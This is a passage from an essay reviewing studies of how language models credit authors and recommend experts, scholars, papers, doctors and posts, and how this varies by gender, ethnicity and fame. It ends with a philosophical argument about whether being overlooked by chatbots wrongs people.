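| Claude Sonnet 4.6, White men | 54.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Black women | 68.9% | 13.5% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.1 gave White men's quotations to the wrong person about twice as often as it credited them correctly. It omitted Black women 16.8 percentage points more often than White men, but 9.9 of those points come from White men's quotations that it credited to someone else. Those wrong credits don't benefit White men, so the omission rate exaggerates their advantage for GPT-5.1. It does so less for Claude, where wrong names account for only 4.4 of the 14.5 points. GPT-5.1's greater tendency to guess an author for White men's quotations may still be meaningful. Perhaps those quotations look more like the ones in books of quotations, but nobody seems to have tested this.

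A model can also be better than another at naming authors when asked directly, yet credit them less often when asked indirectly. GPT-5.1 scored 26.7 percent on the direct prompt and Kimi-K2.5 scored 22.5 percent, but on the indirect prompt Kimi scored 16.4 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 13.0 percent. A company could therefore train a model that stores more names than another model but credits fewer authors.

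The boundary between the two causes is blurry, because models can store facts that they fail to recall, as Calderon and colleagues found. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares how well a model's internal states and its observable output distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In three models, the internal measure showed more knowledge every time, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. Some of what the calculation above counts as ignorance may be stored knowledge that the direct prompt failed to bring out.

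The language of a question, like its wording, can lead a model to credit someone it would otherwise leave out. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, in 12 languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. They collected about 75,900 answers in June 2026. Russians credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while most of the world credits Guglielmo Marconi. The models named Popov in 85 percent of their answers in Russian and 48 percent of their answers in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared in 98 percent of answers in Chinese and 79 percent of the rest. Newton appeared in 100 percent of answers about calculus, to the nearest percent, whatever the language.

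A model has the same parameters whether the question is in Russian or English, so the models had Popov's name available and often didn't use it. Longer answers don't explain the difference, since answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average. The size of the claimant's Wikipedia article in that language doesn't explain it either. The experiment can't show whether a question in English makes Popov harder to recall or seem less worth mentioning. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that the language of the answer changed along with that of the question.

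Two of their other results bear on AttriBench. When asked only who invented something, models presented one claimant as settled fact and mentioned no rival in 11.2 percent of answers. When the question named two claimants, they did so in only 3.1 percent. Part of that drop is almost automatic, because a model that answers "A or B?" will usually repeat both names, but supplying an author's name has an effect in the same direction. Longer answers also named more people, and models that gave short answers omitted rivals more often, so some of the difference between models in how much credit they give comes from answer length. AttriBench asked for brief summaries, so chatbots that answer at their usual length would probably leave out fewer authors, though it is hard to predict whether the gap between groups would also narrow.

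### How much the matching can bear

The general dispute over controlling for fame applies to AttriBench, because it can't measure any disadvantage that kept Black women from becoming famous in the first place. It also has some problems of its own.

The number of Google results for an author's name measures the author's fame, but a quotation can be much more or less famous than its author. A novelist with a million results may have written one widely repeated line and a hundred that few people know. If the collection contained famous lines by White men and obscure lines by everyone else, the models would do better on White men because the quotations were better known, even if race and gender had no direct effect.

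The team checked this by searching Google for the exact words of 3,188 of the quotations together with the author's name. Black women's quotations appeared alongside their names about as often as White men's did. White women's did so roughly a fifth less often, which might explain a little of the lower accuracy in crediting them. This is a good answer to the objection for the gap between White men and Black women.

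It doesn't show how often people repeat a quotation without naming the author, or under somebody else's name. Suppose posters and social media posts quote Alice Walker without naming her more often than they do a White man of similar fame. Both authors could still have the same number of pages that include both the name and the words. But the model would have seen many more copies of Walker's lines without her name, and would learn to continue them that way. This would be a version of what Li and Shi found for software, where a tool becomes well known and its maker doesn't. The disparity would be just as real, but the model would have learned it from other people's failure to credit her.

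Namesakes can also inflate an author's Google results, just as they inflated some citation counts in Li's study. Berman and colleagues think this is rare among public figures. They also compared Google's counts with how often each name occurs in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. The two correlated strongly (0.85 in the first dataset and 0.77 in the second), but the Dolma counts also include namesakes, so this can't rule the problem out. The problem is probably most serious for the Asian authors, if their names are as widely shared as those of the East Asian researchers in Li's study. The size of their gap is therefore uncertain. But on average their gap in omission is also the widest in the second dataset, so some of it would likely remain after correcting for namesakes.

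The matching also does not account for the authors' occupations or when they lived. Critics have written about the context of lines from much-studied novels, but there may be hardly any such writing about a line from an interview with a singer. If White men in the collection are more often novelists and philosophers, their occupation could explain part of their lead.

The second formula, S_evid, counts an answer as suppression if it names the wrong person or nobody. Readers told that Llama-4 Maverick suppressed 25.6 percent of Black women's quotations would naturally assume that the women's names were missing, but an unknown part of that figure could be answers that named someone else. The success of the "if relevant" prompt suggests that most were omissions, because a model that had confused the authors would presumably have kept confusing them.

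Finally, most of the models answered without generating reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts more than its recall of popular ones. For the many people who now use chatbots with reasoning switched on, the part of the gap that comes from recall may be smaller than AttriBench suggests. Reasoning might do less to reduce reticence, since a model can recall the name and still leave it out.

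### Credit for what one did not write

When a text is attributed to the wrong person, the author loses the credit and someone else gets it. That person may welcome the attribution if the text is a line by Maya Angelou, but is less likely to if it is a threat or a libel. The police and social media companies sometimes use software to work out who wrote an anonymous text, and in those cases the person identified has nothing to gain.

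Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, asked whether everyone runs the same risk of being named in this way. They tested five small models rather than chatbots. Each model turns a person's writing into a vector, so that texts in a similar style end up close together. Given an unsigned text, the model ranks all the candidate authors by how close their writing is to that text, and an investigator looks at the top of the list.

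If there are N_h candidates and N_q unsigned texts, a random ranking would put each candidate in the top k about E_k = k × N_q / N_h times, which the researchers round up. Let c_j be the number of times that candidate j actually gets there. The misattribution unfairness index is

MAUI_k = Σⱼ max(0, c_j − E_k) / (k × (N_q − E_k))

Say there are 1,000 candidates, 200 texts and shortlists of ten. Each candidate should then appear on about two shortlists. Somebody who appears on 12 adds 10 to the top of the fraction. The bottom is 10 × 198 = 1,980, which is what the top would come to if the same ten people filled every shortlist. The index therefore runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is the least fair. (Chance alone puts some people above the expected number, so even a random ranking would score more than 0, and low scores don't mean much.)

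On a set of Reddit comments with 111,396 candidates, the scores for shortlists of ten ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. SBERT, a general-purpose model, put one Reddit user on 39 times as many shortlists as expected. More accurate models were not necessarily fairer. On a set of blogs, the model LUAR placed the true author in its top eight 97 percent of the time and scored 0.26, while the least accurate model did so 45 percent of the time and had the fairest score, 0.14.

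Much of the risk fell on people whose writing was close to the average. Their style had something in common with everyone else's, so they kept appearing on shortlists for texts they hadn't written. On the blogs, most of the models also had more trouble identifying these people when the text was their own, which could leave them without credit for their own work as well as under suspicion for other people's.

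Alipoormolabashi and colleagues deliberately used no demographic data, so their index can't show whether any social group is at greater risk. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested for such differences among Reddit users who display their gender, native language or year of birth next to their usernames. They trained a simple classifier on about 5,000 words from each user, then had it assign newer comments to one of 4, 8 or 16 candidates. When the true author was among the candidates, they found no significant difference in error rates between men, women and transgender users, between native and non-native speakers of English, or between two generations.

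Next they removed the true author, so that every answer would be wrong. The classifier then tended to pick someone from the same group. It attributed women's comments to other women more often than to men, and men's comments to other men more often than to women. The tendency was most consistent for non-native speakers who shared a native language. So when the real author isn't on the list, people from the author's group are more likely to be suspected. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues had warned against this, arguing that one suspect's demographic group shouldn't bring scrutiny on all its members.

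These classifiers compare writing styles, whereas a chatbot mostly relies on which names its training text has associated with similar words. Mistakes like the classifiers' would tend to move credit from one Black woman to another, so the group's overall visibility would hardly change. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper, it had picked a famous one in his field. If errors with quotations also favour famous people, much of the credit that Black women lose may go to White men, who had the most Google results in the original collection. Berman and colleagues report, at least indirectly, how often the models named the wrong author, but not who that author was. The researchers could find out by labelling the race and gender of the people named in the wrong answers they already have.

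## Being chosen: lists of experts, papers and professionals

An auditor can check whether a model named the right author for a quotation, but a request for experts has many acceptable answers, and any list must omit most of them. Audits of such lists have reached different conclusions, partly because they compare the lists with different populations. They also differ in whether the model must recall names or choose from names it is given.

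### Physicists on request

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six models to recommend physicists. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Mixtral 8x7B and four versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, all of which are now old. From 9 December 2024 to 8 January 2025, the researchers gave each model the same prompts three times a day. The prompts asked for:

- the 5 or 100 most influential experts in physics
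- experts in physics education research or in condensed matter physics
- physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s
- early-career or senior physicists
- "statistical twins" of a named person, meaning people with a similar academic profile

The reference population was the 468,090 people who published in American Physical Society (APS) journals between 1893 and 2020. The team inferred their gender and ethnicity from their names.

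Averaged over the tasks, the models' lists had roughly the same mix of male, female and gender-neutral names as the APS records. Male names were over-represented, female names slightly so, and neutral names under-represented. The shortage of neutral names may have little to do with gender, since romanised Chinese and Korean names are often neutral and the models also recommended too few people with Asian names.

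The average hides some differences between tasks. When asked for the five most influential experts, four of the six models named only men. A list that short could easily contain only men by chance. If 14 percent of physicists were women, as in condensed matter physics, 47 percent of randomly drawn lists of five would contain no women. Repeating the prompt 93 times added little evidence, because the team used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. In physics education research, where women are 32 percent of authors, four of the models named a higher share of women than they did in condensed matter.

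The gap by ethnicity was clearer. All six models under-represented Asian names, the largest labelled group in the APS records, and over-represented White names, the second largest. Most also slightly over-represented Latino and Black names. However, in the team's check of 460 authors, the labelling software identified 99 percent of the Asian authors but only 65 percent of the White ones, and left the rest unlabelled. At those rates, it would count a group of 50 White and 40 Asian authors as about 33 and 40, so White authors could be the largest group in the records. The gap would remain if the software missed the same share of White names in the models' lists, but it would be smaller than measured if the software recognised famous White physicists more easily than ordinary ones.

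The bigger problem is the baseline, because most of the prompts asked for influential or senior people, while the comparison was with everyone who had ever published in an APS journal. The models favoured eminent people. About half of Gemma's recommendations were Nobel laureates, and the people models listed as top-five experts, senior physicists or twins of famous scientists frequently ranked above the 78th percentile for publications and citations. Scholars based in the United States made up 30 percent of the APS population but more than 50 percent of the recommendations in every task. The models' preference for famous people could explain some of the gaps by ethnicity and country, but Barolo and colleagues did not match people by fame to check.

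Asking the models for early-career physicists didn't work well as a way to get less famous names. The best model got the career stage right only a little over half the time, and all but one of the models were more accurate for senior physicists than for early-career ones.

### Similar names offered as similar scholars

For the twins task, the researchers used five pairs, each with a woman and a man: the famous network scientists Réka Albert and Albert-László Barabási, two randomly selected physicists, the politicians Kamala Harris and Emmanuel Macron, the fictional television physicists Leslie Winkle and Sheldon Cooper, and two made-up names.

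All four Llama models listed people with Latino names as twins of the randomly selected male physicist, who had a Spanish name. The two largest also listed a disproportionate number of women when the reference person was a woman. Llama 3.1 70B's physics twins for Harris included women of colour with influential positions in their fields. Only Gemma's output included a question about what "twin" meant.

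Harris has no physics record for a twin to resemble, so the model must have used something else, such as her gender, ethnicity or prominence. The physicist with the Spanish name is a less convincing case, because his closest colleagues may also have Spanish names, and a model that looked only at his work could then produce a similar list. The models also matched on more than names, since the twins they suggested for Albert and Barabási often had similar publication and citation records, with a slightly closer match for Albert.

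If names do influence the search, a user who asks for "another physicist like" a man with an English name will tend to get more men with English names. Women and Latino physicists would come up mostly when the user already had one in mind.

### Where the person asking seems to be

The second study in this series tests interventions. The third, also called *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), compares recommendations from 43 models with records of 6.7 million scholars in biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. The models include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since been replaced.

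Each prompt assigned the model a role (a recruiter or a doctoral student seeking an adviser) and a location (Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa). The prompts were in English, Spanish or German and asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a given subfield. Repeating every combination ten times produced 928,800 queries.

To find out which of these details mattered, the team fitted a regression for each outcome and calculated the share of the variation that went with each factor:

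ω² = (SS_f − df_f × MS_res) / (SS_total + MS_res)

SS_total is the total variation in the outcome, and SS_f is the part associated with factor f, such as location. MS_res measures the variation the regression doesn't explain, and df_f is the number of categories in the factor minus one. The subtraction removes the variation that a factor with that many categories would appear to explain by chance.

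Location had an ω² of 0.31 for the variety of countries in the lists and 0.24 for the variety of ethnicities. Role and language had almost no effect on any outcome. The choice of model also had little effect on who appeared, accounting for only 2 to 7 percent of the explained variation in the four measures of representation that the researchers examined most closely. Larger models gave more accurate answers but not more representative ones, which makes it less likely that Barolo's results were specific to small models.

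The null result for language seems to conflict with Guey and colleagues, who found that models credited Alexander Popov with inventing radio far more often in Russian. But the regression averages the effect of Spanish over all five locations, so if writing in Spanish helped only scholars in Ecuador, most of that effect would be lost in the average. The outcomes also describe the make-up of each list, not which people are on it. Two lists can have the same ethnic mix but no names in common, so a student writing in Spanish might get different names from one writing in English.

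The models recommended relatively few scholars based in Ecuador, even when the prompt mentioned the country. Compared with Germany, the share of recommended scholars who worked in the specified country was about 30 percentage points lower for Ecuador and 18 points higher for Japan. Either the models have learned about few Ecuadorian professors or few exist in the chosen subfields, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

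The scores for ethnic parity are harder to interpret because they compare each list with scholars worldwide rather than with scholars in the country concerned. Germany scored highest, and Ecuador and South Africa scored about 0.12 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. A student in Quito who wants an adviser nearby should get a list with a larger share of Latino names than there is among scholars worldwide, but such a list would score lower. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that taking account of location can be useful.

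The number of names requested had a large effect on parity. Lists of ten scored about 0.20 higher for gender than single names, mostly because a single name can't reflect a mix of genders. Parity scores from audits that use lists of different lengths therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Two audits of recommended research

In He's name-swap test, models chose references for 660 papers from 22 fields. The pools held 20, 30 or 48 references with invented male or female authors, and in the main experiments the model selected ten. Each reference appeared at the same place in the list under both sets of names. The measure of bias was

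NSD = (r_m − r_f) / (r_m + r_f)

Here r_m is the share of times the model selected a reference with male authors when shown one, and r_f is the same rate for female authors. The score runs from −1, if the model selects only references by women, to 1, if it selects only references by men.

| Model | Mostly male pools | Mostly female pools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.011 | 0.011 |
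| Claude Haiku | 0.016 | −0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.020 | −0.021 |

A score of 0.031 means GPT-4o selected a reference about 6 percent more often when its authors had male names. It favoured men in both kinds of pool, while the two Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority. In a field where men write most of the papers, both patterns help men. GPT-4o's bias towards men was about half as strong in the social sciences as in the natural sciences.

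GPT-4o showed no significant preference in evenly split pools, which is puzzling because a simple preference for male names should appear there too. The design may partly explain this. Giving every reference a turn in the minority takes four runs for a pool of 20 with five minority references, but only two for an even pool. The even pools therefore provided less data per paper, so a preference of a few percent might have gone undetected. It's also possible that GPT-4o responds to names only when one gender stands out.

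Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found no significant gap. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 to recommend 50 important scholars, each with a well-known work, in machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They compared the recommendations with their own lists of 50 scholars, compiled from citation counts and their knowledge of the fields.

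The models' lists had almost the same proportions of men and women as the reference lists, and men dominated both. The proportions by race and by whether scholars came from developed countries did not differ significantly either. The small differences were mostly in the opposite direction to the expected bias. GPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer White scholars than the reference lists, and all three models named more scholars from developing countries.

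This is useful evidence against a large bias, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Suppose a reference list of 50 scholars includes ten women and a model's list of 50 includes five. The model has halved women's share, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16). Tian and colleagues reject the hypothesis that models favour men because they found no significant difference, but that isn't enough to reject it. They do acknowledge that 50 is a small sample.

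Their check for errors may also have removed some of the people of interest, because it counted any article with fewer than 100 citations as false. A model that named a real but little-cited researcher would have got no credit for it. Under this rule, precision was 20 percent for Claude, 15 percent for GPT-4o and 3 percent for GLM-4.

The two studies don't contradict each other. In the mostly male pools in He's study, GPT-4o's preference would reduce the number of women in a list of 50 from ten to about 9.5, a change too small for Tian's comparison to detect. He's study also used invented authors, so names were the only information the models had about them. The models in Tian's study had to recall real people, whose fame could easily outweigh a slight response to a name.

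Different baselines also explain why Tian's results differ from Barolo's. Barolo and colleagues found that models favoured highly cited physicists, while Tian and colleagues found that the papers models recommended had fewer citations on average than those on the reference lists. Moderately famous researchers can be cited more than their profession as a whole but less than its 50 leading members. Similarly, a list can under-represent Asian scholars relative to their share of a field while matching their share of its elite. However, the studies cover different fields, so we can't conclude from them that fame accounts for the under-representation of Asian physicists.

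Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested the effect of prestige more directly. They kept each paper's title and abstract but swapped other details, such as authors, venue and citation count, between high-prestige and low-prestige papers. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each recommended one paper out of ten. The swap changed 39 percent of the recommendations, and the changes tended to favour whichever paper now looked more prestigious. Some recommendations might have changed anyway, because the models ran at default settings, which involve some randomness.

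The experiment suggests that prestige can have a much larger effect than the gender of a name, although it wasn't about social groups and the 39 percent is not comparable with He's scores. If women or researchers in poorer countries publish less often in famous venues, a model that ignored their names could still pass over their papers.

### Choosing a doctor

For physicians, ratings and prices can take the place of citations. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) showed models five invented family doctors at a time and asked which one a patient should book. They randomly varied each doctor's rating, number of reviews, fee, experience and other details, as well as the name, which suggested a gender and one of five ethnicities. The seven models, GPT-4o-mini and six small open models, gave 40,068 usable responses.

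The researchers fixed their hypotheses before analysing the main data. Two were null hypotheses, one that a name's gender makes no difference and the other that its ethnicity makes none. They also decided in advance to treat a gap within 1.5 percentage points as negligible, so they could conclude that two groups get equal treatment only if the data ruled out a larger gap in either direction. This avoids the problem with Tian's test, where failure to find a gap in a small sample could be mistaken for equal treatment.

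The data rejected both null hypotheses, but not in the direction that studies of human discrimination would suggest. Each of the five doctors had, on average, a 20 percent chance of being chosen.

| Change to a doctor's details | Change in chance of recommendation (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female instead of male name | +2.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| South Asian instead of White name | +2.9 | 1.7 to 4.0 |
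| Hispanic instead of White name | +2.8 | 1.7 to 3.9 |
| Black instead of White name | +1.3 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| East Asian instead of White name | +0.3 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 | 30.5 to 32.3 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 | −21.0 to −19.1 |
| Fifth instead of first in the list | −6.2 | −7.3 to −5.0 |

The effect of the fee can be used to express the other effects in dollars. Adding $100 to the fee lost a doctor 20 points, or 0.2 points per dollar, so the 2.5-point advantage of a female name was worth as much as a $12.50 discount. Gender or ethnicity was mentioned in at most 0.03 percent of the models' explanations.

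For East Asian names, the whole interval lies within the 1.5-point margin, which is evidence of equal treatment and not just a failure to detect a difference. This result holds only for men and women combined. When the researchers split the names by gender and ethnicity, no group's interval was narrow enough to establish equal treatment with White men.

The positive results are less certain than their intervals suggest. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only four first names and four surnames, and the models treated names within the same combination differently. One or two names that the models chose often could therefore explain some of the apparent preference for a group. Gillani and Baig advise against reading the estimates as precise effects of gender or ethnicity. The preference for women also varied by model and was close to zero in Gemma 3.

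In a small extra test, four newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, chose doctors with East Asian names 31 to 36 percent of the time and those with White names 12 to 19 percent of the time. All four were tested on the same 50 sets of doctors, so they would all favour East Asian names if those names happened to appear next to high ratings or low fees. Gillani and Baig kept these results out of their main analysis.

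### Preferences for content

In the doctor experiment, identity could only have an effect through names. A model can also favour a group without seeing any names, by preferring the kind of thing its members write. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, tested this with 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter/X users who had reported their age, gender, race and other characteristics in a survey. Using self-reported characteristics avoids the errors of guessing people's groups from their names.

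GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked ten posts out of 100, over and over. For each group, the researchers calculated

skew = group's share of the recommended posts − group's share of the posts passed over

When given only the text, the models over-represented authors aged 65 and over by an average of 3.5 percentage points and under-represented those aged 25 to 34 by an average of 2.7. They under-represented Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Gender had no consistent effect, since Claude and Gemini favoured men and GPT-4o Mini mildly favoured women.

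Much of the age gap probably comes from the topics people write about. When the models were given a neutral instruction to rank the posts, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the recommended posts than among the rest. Such posts made up 48.7 percent of what the oldest authors wrote and 15.3 percent of what the youngest wrote.

Pagan and colleagues estimated the demographic effects again, controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features, to see how much of them content explained. Of 78 statistically significant effects, 25 lost significance, and the typical effect shrank by about a third. The disadvantage for Black authors remained significant only in Claude. The remaining effects could reflect features of the writing that the team didn't measure, or the models may infer an author's group from the text.

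Telling the models each author's characteristics changed the results surprisingly little, but they already had the number of likes, retweets and followers, which generally widened the existing gaps. The experiment didn't test models given only the text and the author's characteristics, so it can't show that models ignore identity in general.

The instructions could matter more than either. Men's advantage went from near zero when the models were asked for popular posts to 11.5 points when they were asked for controversial ones. Whether such a gap is unfair depends partly on the request. A user who wants informative posts may be glad to get news, even if older people write more of it. That defence is weaker for the neutral instruction, because the user expressed no preference and the model still favoured news.

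A name-swap test would miss this kind of inequality, because the text stays the same whatever name appears above it. However, the effects on any single post were small, and the survey sample was older and more politically centrist than the platform's users.

### Names found on the web

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four systems with web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. Żatuchin, the only author, has a commercial interest in Rankfor.AI, which paid for the study and sells measurements of how visible its clients are to AI systems. The paper discloses this and publishes its combined data and methods, but the company stands to gain if professionals worry that chatbots overlook them, or if they distrust simpler measurements.

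The systems answered 2,400 queries on 24 July 2026 and named at least one individual in 25.8 percent of the answers. Grok 4.5 did so in 38 percent, Perplexity Sonar Pro in 34 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 21.8 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3 percent. In nine pairs of matched questions, 36.7 percent of answers to the English versions named an individual, compared with 15.6 percent for the local-language versions. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

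Searching introduced new errors. When asked about Warsaw, the systems sometimes cited car dealers in Warsaw, Indiana. About 4.7 percent of citations for Warsaw led to local American businesses like these.

Żatuchin also tried measuring visibility by counting how often the systems mentioned people on a fixed roster of 939 professionals from LinkedIn. The systems mentioned only 26 of these people. Roster names accounted for 128 of the 27,293 phrases in the answers that looked like names, or 0.47 percent. That figure understates the roster's coverage, because many of those phrases were not people's names. A separate program that looked for people without using the roster found 1,876 mentions, and 128 is 6.8 percent of that.

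Even so, matching answers against the roster gave a badly wrong result for Poland. It found no matches in 600 answers, while the other program found individuals in 31.3 percent of them. The systems were naming Polish professionals who weren't on the list. An audit of experts that counts only the people in its own database runs the same risk. Barolo and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that some of the names they could not find in the APS records may belong to real scientists.

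Name-matching software can also miss some groups' names more often than others. When Żatuchin put each name from the roster into a simple sentence, the software missed 14.3 percent of names overall and 33.5 percent of Dutch names. It missed all 67 Dutch names that contained a lower-case particle, such as "van der". The audit would record these people as invisible even if a chatbot recommended them in every answer.

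The study reports no results by gender or ethnicity. Only 26 people from the roster were ever named, and Żatuchin estimates that with so few, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more.

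## Why being overlooked might wrong someone

When a chatbot's list leaves out the chestnut pathologist, it doesn't insult her or take away anything she had. Audits can measure how much more often this happens to women than to men, but it takes an argument to show that it wrongs anyone. One version has four premises:

1. Credit for one's work is a good, and it is possible to wrong people by denying it to them.
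2. Language models now hand out enough of this good for their omissions to matter.
3. They hand it out partly by group membership, beyond what differences in contribution explain.
4. The wrong is distinct from stereotyping and from the loss of an opportunity, such as a job or a fee.

If all four premises are true, differential visibility is a wrong in its own right. But each premise faces a serious objection, and some premises are easier to defend for the credit due to an author like Alice Walker than for places on a list of experts.

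### Who has a claim to credit

Wanting credit doesn't give anyone a claim to it. The German philosopher Axel Honneth offers one account of what overlooked people are missing. His *Invisibilidad*, the Spanish version of an essay that appeared in English in 2001, begins with Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*. White people look straight through the novel's Black narrator, though he is a man of flesh and blood. Honneth points out that they must notice him in order to look through him. They withhold a sign, such as a smile or a nod, that he counts.

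On this account, such signs work as small promises. Someone who greets a stranger respectfully shows that he is prepared to treat the stranger well and to limit his own self-interest in doing so. Honneth takes this from Kant, who described respect as the idea of a worth that checks one's self-love. Withholding the sign in public tells the other person that he lacks that worth. This varies in seriousness, from a guest who innocently forgets to greet an acquaintance at a party, to a householder who overlooks the cleaner because she seems unimportant to him, to Ellison's white characters, who look through the narrator on purpose.

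GPT-5.1's answer about Walker's quotation resembles this in one way, because the model could name her when asked. If a model has stored nothing about the pathologist, her case doesn't resemble it at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* distinguishes identifying someone, as when we recognise a friend in the street, from acknowledging their status, achievements or rights. Model recognition means identifying people, while Ellison's narrator complains that nobody acknowledges him.

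Even Walker's case fits only loosely. A language model has no self-interest to limit for her sake, and its failure to mention her doesn't signal how it will treat her later. A reader may feel snubbed on her behalf, but it's hard to identify anyone who snubbed her.

In *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser (1996) locates the injury in social relations, so people can suffer it without being snubbed. They suffer it when institutionalised patterns of interpretation and value keep them from taking part in social life as peers, whatever others think of them and however they feel about it themselves. She calls the standard of taking part as peers "participatory parity". One of her reasons for leaving psychology out is that focusing on victims' damaged self-image can slide into blaming them, while focusing on other people's prejudice seems to require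 policing beliefs. Her account suits language models better because software can help to shut people out without having any attitude towards them.

But Fraser argues that people have an equal right to pursue esteem under fair conditions, not an equal right to esteem itself, which would mean nothing if everybody received it. Credit for good work is a form of esteem, so even being good at her job doesn't entitle the pathologist to a place on the list. She can object, though, if being a woman makes a place harder to earn.

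Copyright law gives authors a firmer claim to credit. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, lets them claim authorship of a work even after selling the economic rights to it, so the treaty treats credit as an interest separate from payment. Article 10 allows fair quotation but requires anyone quoting to name the source, and the author if the source names one. Countries apply the treaty unevenly, however, and United States federal law grants an express right of attribution only to the creators of certain works of visual art.

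The law gives limited protection in the cases discussed here. Copyright protects an author's expression, not facts or discoveries, so Nettie Stevens could not have used it against the textbooks that credited Edmund B. Wilson with her finding about chromosomes. When a user pastes in a line by Walker and asks about its context, the user is the one quoting her, so it is doubtful that the treaty requires the answer to name her.

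Nobody has a claim to be mentioned in every answer, and an answer about chestnut blight that named everyone who had studied it would be useless. A more defensible premise is that a model needs a good reason to leave out an author's name when it discusses their work so closely that a careful writer would name them. When a model lists experts, each expert has a claim only to fair consideration. Brevity can be a good reason to omit a name, but only if the model applies it to all authors alike.

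### Small omissions and large numbers

A critic can accept all this and still think the problem is trivial. One missed phone call doesn't damage a forty-year career, and a journalist who dislikes the chatbot's list can use a search engine.

Suppose people ask chatbots for chestnut experts 10,000 times a year and get five names each time. If women get 12 percent of those 50,000 mentions instead of 30 percent, they get 6,000 instead of 15,000. Spread over 300 women, that is 30 fewer mentions each. If one mention in a hundred leads to a call from a journalist, the average woman misses a call about every three years, which she would hardly notice. As a group, the women miss 90 calls a year, and readers of the resulting articles hear from noticeably fewer women.

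Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes a wrong that exists only in accumulation. She imagines a member of a ruling elite whom people believe too readily throughout his upbringing, until he becomes dogmatic and impervious to criticism. No single conversation wrongs him enough to count, but together they may have made a fool of him. Fricker calls the example semi-fanciful, and it concerns too much credibility, but the same reasoning seems to apply to people who get too little credit, if they are repeatedly overlooked.

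A hundred journalists using their own address books would overlook different people, so someone one journalist missed might get a call from another. That is less likely when a chatbot gives them all much the same five names.

Searching helps only users who suspect that something is missing, and a reader who would object to a demeaning sentence may not notice an omission. But anyone who asks for five experts knows there are others, and anyone who gets an answer about a quotation without an author can ask who wrote it. Users can't see the pattern of omissions in a single answer, because it shows up only over many.

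The evidence on scale is the weakest part of the premise. Kirsten and colleagues observe that people increasingly use these systems as sources of knowledge, which makes it plausible that omissions have consequences. But the audits count names in chatbots' answers, and nobody seems to have followed the people left out to see whether they get fewer calls, invitations or citations.

### Passing on fame that others created

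The audits support the premise about group membership for some models and tasks. In 2024, models were less likely to recognise female physicists than male ones with similar records, and the models tested in AttriBench credited Black women less often than White men of similar fame. The evidence on recommendations is mixed, and the models favoured women in the experiment with invented doctors.

Where there is a gap in visibility, a company could reply that editors, prize committees and journalists made some people famous, and its model only learned from what they wrote. On this view, a complaint about the list of chestnut experts should go to them.

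Engelmann and Susser give a reason to doubt that an output is acceptable just because it reflects the world accurately. They discuss Safiya Noble's study of image searches, in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, but arguably reinforced associations that keep women in lower-status work. Engelmann and Susser therefore follow Fraser in asking whether an output helps or hinders people in taking part as equals, rather than whether it is accurate. They concede that there are reasonable arguments for the accurate results, and that departing from accuracy may reduce reliability and trust. They also think that no metric can settle such cases, so people have to debate them in public.

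Their paper is about how models depict groups, so applying it to the names of individual scholars extends its argument. The extension works better for requests that hundreds of people could satisfy, such as for someone to explain why a tree is dying, than for requests with one correct answer, such as for the five most-cited authors.

An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is closer to the expert lists. Fricker (2017) retells it in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*. Officials choose expert witnesses from a list that nobody has updated for a long time, so the same white men testify again and again. People who would have been on an updated list never get asked. The official who picks a name may have had no part in drawing up the list, and perhaps no one is to blame for its being out of date, but it still keeps people from testifying.

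A model trained on decades of old text is in some ways like that list. "We didn't write it" is a fair excuse at first, but less so once someone has pointed out who is missing. Fricker makes a related point about prejudice, that people can be to blame for injustices they did not intend.

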